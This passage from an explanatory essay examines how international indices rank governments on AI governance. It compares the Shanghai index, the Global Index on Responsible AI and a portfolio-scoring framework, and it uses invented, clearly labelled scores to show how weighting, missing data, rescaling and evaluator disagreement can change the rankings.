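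That last score is surprisingly high for a country whose government opposes most binding AI rules. Half of the responsibility dimension measures "openness", which includes taking part in international standards and initiatives, and the United States ranks first in the world on it. Rotenberg moved the country down to Tier III partly because it had withdrawn from 66 international organisations. *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) adds that the United States decided to leave UNESCO, the UN body behind a widely adopted recommendation on AI ethics. Two indices published within months of each other give nearly opposite assessments of American cooperation. The most likely reason is that one is based on the direction of policy and the other mostly on counts of memberships, initiatives and joint research papers, which change more slowly.

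China comes second in the Shanghai index but is in Tier IV of the other tiered index. The Shanghai report says that its four dimensions fit closely with ideas China promotes, and it concludes by recommending a Chinese approach. It also argues that older indices emphasise capability because rich countries are ahead in it. That is a fair criticism of some of them, but the same suspicion should apply to the Shanghai index, since China does well on the dimensions it added. Funding can raise similar doubts. Britain's foreign ministry helped to fund the Global Index on Responsible AI, for example, though Britain then dropped from fourth place to seventh.

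### Scoring a whole portfolio of policies

In August 2026 Prabhakar and colleagues proposed a stricter way to compare governments' written policies. They score a "portfolio", meaning all the official instruments in force or adopted by a stated date, so that an evaluator cannot pick a country's best law and ignore the rest. They treat the EU as a unit alongside seven countries, including Britain and the United States. The method excludes state laws unless the evaluator declares a wider scope beforehand.

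An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluator fixes the cutoff date, the level of government and the types of document that count.
2. The evaluator lists every instrument with its date and legal status, before giving any score.
3. For each item in the framework, the evaluator searches the portfolio and cites the provision that supports the score.
4. Where several evaluators take part, each of them scores independently and keeps a record of the original scores before they discuss their differences.
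5. A formula combines the scores, and the evaluator reports the result for each category beside the total.

The framework has 25 criteria in five categories: risk governance and safety, effectiveness and feasibility, comprehensiveness, users' rights, and socioeconomic impact. Each criterion breaks down into several sub-criteria, which evaluators score from 1 to 5 against written descriptions called anchors:

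| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | A defined search finds no relevant provision |
| 2 | The portfolio mentions the issue, but without a specific commitment or anyone responsible |
| 3 | There is a concrete provision, but its scope or authority is incomplete |
| 4 | Clear provisions cover the main points and show how the commitment works |
| 5 | The provisions also set out in detail who does what, by which procedure |

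The total is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_{c} w_c \sum_{j} w_{j|c} \sum_{k} w_{k|cj}\, s_{cjk}$$

Here $s_{cjk}$ is the score for sub-criterion $k$ under criterion $j$ in category $c$, and each $w$ is a weight. The weights at each level add up to one. By default every category counts for a fifth, and the criteria within a category share its weight equally.

Prabhakar and colleagues score a rule's legal force separately from its level of detail. For example, Singapore's non-binding guidance on AI gets a 2 for legal status, while the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act get a 5. These scores illustrate a single sub-criterion. Prabhakar and colleagues publish no full country scores, so nobody can yet use their framework to say that one government is ahead.

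The separation is a real improvement, but the default weights nearly hide it. Legal status is one of at least four sub-criteria under enforceability, enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, and the category counts for a fifth. The largest share that legal status can have in the total is therefore

$$\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{120} \approx 0.8\%$$

If Singapore turned its guidance into a binding law and its score rose from 2 to 5 on this item alone, its total would rise by at most 0.025 on a five-point scale. Most people asking who leads on regulation would want that change to count for much more.

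Prabhakar and colleagues recommend that readers look at the category results first and treat the total as a rough summary. They also allow a study of advanced models to put more weight on testing and intervention, provided its researchers declare the weights before scoring and also report the default result. This is good advice, though probably few readers follow it.

### How the weights can choose the winner

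The example below shows how much a ranking depends on its weights. The scores are invented for illustration, though they roughly follow the three jurisdictions' reputations.

| | Binding duties | Testing | Convening | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Britain | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose an index gives half the weight to one of the four and a sixth to each of the others. With half on binding duties, for example, the EU would get

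$$\frac{1}{2} \times 5 + \frac{1}{6} \times (3 + 2 + 3) \approx 3.83$$

The same invented scores can put any of the three first:

| Weights | EU | Britain | United States | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 | EU |
| Half on binding duties | 3.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 | EU |
| Half on testing | 3.17 | 3.67 | 3.00 | Britain |
| Half on leverage | 3.17 | 2.33 | 3.67 | United States |

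Someone who wanted a particular winner could choose the weights after seeing the scores and still present the result as a neutral calculation. Fixing the weights before scoring prevents this, but the weights may still be wrong, so a careful index also includes a sensitivity analysis, which shows the results under other reasonable weights. If the order changes as easily as it does here, the index does not show who leads.

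Even with equal weights, a ranking depends on how the indicators are divided up. The EU wins the equally weighted example partly because binding duties and convening have one column each. If diplomacy had two columns, say for hosting summits and signing declarations, Britain would gain. The Shanghai report divides its weights equally at every level and acknowledges that an indicator in a smaller group therefore counts for more. As a result, the number of AI incidents has twice the weight of the number of frontier models.

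The method of averaging is also a choice. Bach and Newman multiply the components of regulatory capacity. A geometric mean applies the same idea to the invented scores by multiplying the four numbers and taking the fourth root. This gives the EU 3.08, the United States 2.78 and Britain 2.24. Britain and the United States tie on a plain average, but Britain falls behind on the geometric mean because its two scores of 1 pull the result down more.

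Averaging the anchors also treats the step from 1 (silence) to 2 (a vague mention) as equal to the step from 4 (a clear rule) to 5 (a fully specified one). The steps may not be equal, as Prabhakar and colleagues accept, so a gap of 0.25 between two countries has no exact meaning.

### When the scores themselves are wrong

Even with well-chosen weights, an index can mislead if its scores are unreliable or invalid. Scores are unreliable if another evaluator would get a different result from the same evidence. They are invalid if they don't measure what the index's name suggests, even if every evaluator agrees on them. The most common threat to validity is treating a law on paper as evidence of what happens in practice. The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy was active. An index that counted only policies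 would also have given credit in the other 45%, where the Global Index found none.

Sometimes a country gets credit for a bill that has not passed. Rotenberg lists Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act among the country's strengths, marked "in progress", but reports later in the same presentation that it failed to pass in 2024. The simplest remedy is to score adoption and implementation separately, as the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI tries to do. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that later studies compare scores from their framework with enforcement actions, compliance records and incident data. Until someone does that, nobody knows whether a high score predicts anything about safety.

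Missing evidence is a particular problem for frontier safety, because governments keep much of their testing secret. An index can handle a gap in three ways. Suppose a country scores 5, 4 and 4 on three items and the fourth is unknown. Treating the unknown item as an absence gives it a 1 and the country an average of 3.5. Leaving it out gives an average of 4.33. The third way is to estimate the missing value from countries that are similar on other data, which the Shanghai index does with a method called k-nearest neighbours. That index also works out some national figures, such as the volume of data, from regional ones.

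Estimating missing values avoids marking a country down because nobody collected its statistics, and it is reasonable for something like the number of connected devices. It is a poor way to fill in missing information about the law, since a country's neighbours don't show whether its own law requires incidents to be reported. Prabhakar and colleagues mark such an item "not scorable", leave it out and report what share of the framework they could score. Their rule also has a drawback, because a government that hides its weakest area avoids a low mark there, but publishing the share lets readers see how much is missing. The American framework for testing frontier models, which was still secret in September 2026, would leave this kind of gap.

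Rankings can count the same evidence more than once, and this is easy to miss. The Shanghai index takes its figure for the maturity of government AI governance from the Government AI Readiness Index, so when both rate a country highly, the two results are not fully independent. The Shanghai index also uses one database of notable models for its indicators on frontier models, open-weight models and open licences, so a single French model that anyone can download could raise France's score three times. Rotenberg's list of 12 metrics includes public participation in AI policy twice, though this may only be a slip in the slides. An index can avoid double counting by requiring separate evidence for every item and merging items that rest on the same facts.

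The scores in the Shanghai index are also relative. For most indicators it rescales the raw figures so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

If an index scores countries from 0 for the lowest to 100 for the highest, a country with 10 data centres scores 20 when the lowest country has none and the highest has 50. If the leader then builds another 50, the country with 10 falls to a score of 10, although nothing there has changed. A fall in the score can therefore mean that a country got worse or that another one improved, and the score alone does not show which.

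Evaluators also disagree. In the invented example, the EU leads under equal weights, but if one evaluator gives it a 4 instead of a 5 for binding duties, all three tie at 3.00. Lawyers could easily differ by one point about a law whose reach over unreleased models is in dispute. The Global Index on Responsible AI hired one expert per country. Local experts know the language and the politics, but a gap between two countries' scores may partly be due to one expert scoring more strictly than the other.

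The standard check is to have two people score the same portfolio separately and calculate how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. For categories without an order, Cohen's kappa does this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the evaluators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70% of items and chance would give 40%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend a weighted version for their five-point scale, in which scores of 1 and 5 count as a worse disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. The larger disagreement counts four times as much with linear weights and 16 times as much with quadratic weights, so researchers have to state beforehand which they will use. For more than two evaluators, Prabhakar and colleagues suggest a similar measure,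 Krippendorff's alpha.

They have not yet tested their own framework in this way, and they advise against drawing conclusions from small differences until someone has. Even perfect agreement would show only that the anchors are clear. Two careful evaluators could agree on every item about Britain's published policy and still miss what AISI achieves through private talks with developers, because the framework is biased towards what governments write down. It could also overrate a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces.

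### The case for having indices

Publishers of indices often claim less for them than headlines do. *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (World Economic Forum, 2025) argues that indices like the AGILE Index are valuable for revealing gaps rather than ranking countries, since some countries have strong strategies but weak enforcement. Hickok and Rotenberg say they aim to identify trends and help policymakers understand the consequences of their choices. For these purposes, the scores for individual items are more useful than the total.

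Indices can also reveal a change that no single document shows. Hickok and Rotenberg write that they have seen no sharper reversal than the American one in five years of publishing their index. They had reported favourably on the United States during Trump's first term, when it helped to create the OECD principles, so the downgrade is hard to dismiss as dislike of one president. The United States also fell in the Global Index on Responsible AI, but this is weaker support than it seems because both indices build on the same OECD and UNESCO texts. Rotenberg's group has also updated its metrics several times since 2021, which makes the trend harder to read.

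The best argument for indices is that the alternative, relying on politicians' claims, is usually worse. When Rishi Sunak, Biden's White House and Thierry Breton claimed leadership in 2023, none of them had to say what would count against the claim. An index needs written criteria, and in a good one others can check them. The Shanghai report publishes every indicator with its source and formula. Without these, readers could not tell that it reuses another index's results or gives the United States full credit for its industry.

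The evidence behind the scores is useful even to someone who rejects the weights, because it shows what a particular country has done. Local experts for the Global Index on Responsible AI collected more than 68,000 data points, and the 2026 edition of the AI and Democratic Values Index runs to 1,739 pages with over 8,500 notes. Only 18% of countries, for example, require their governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, and a minister can act on that finding whatever their country's rank.
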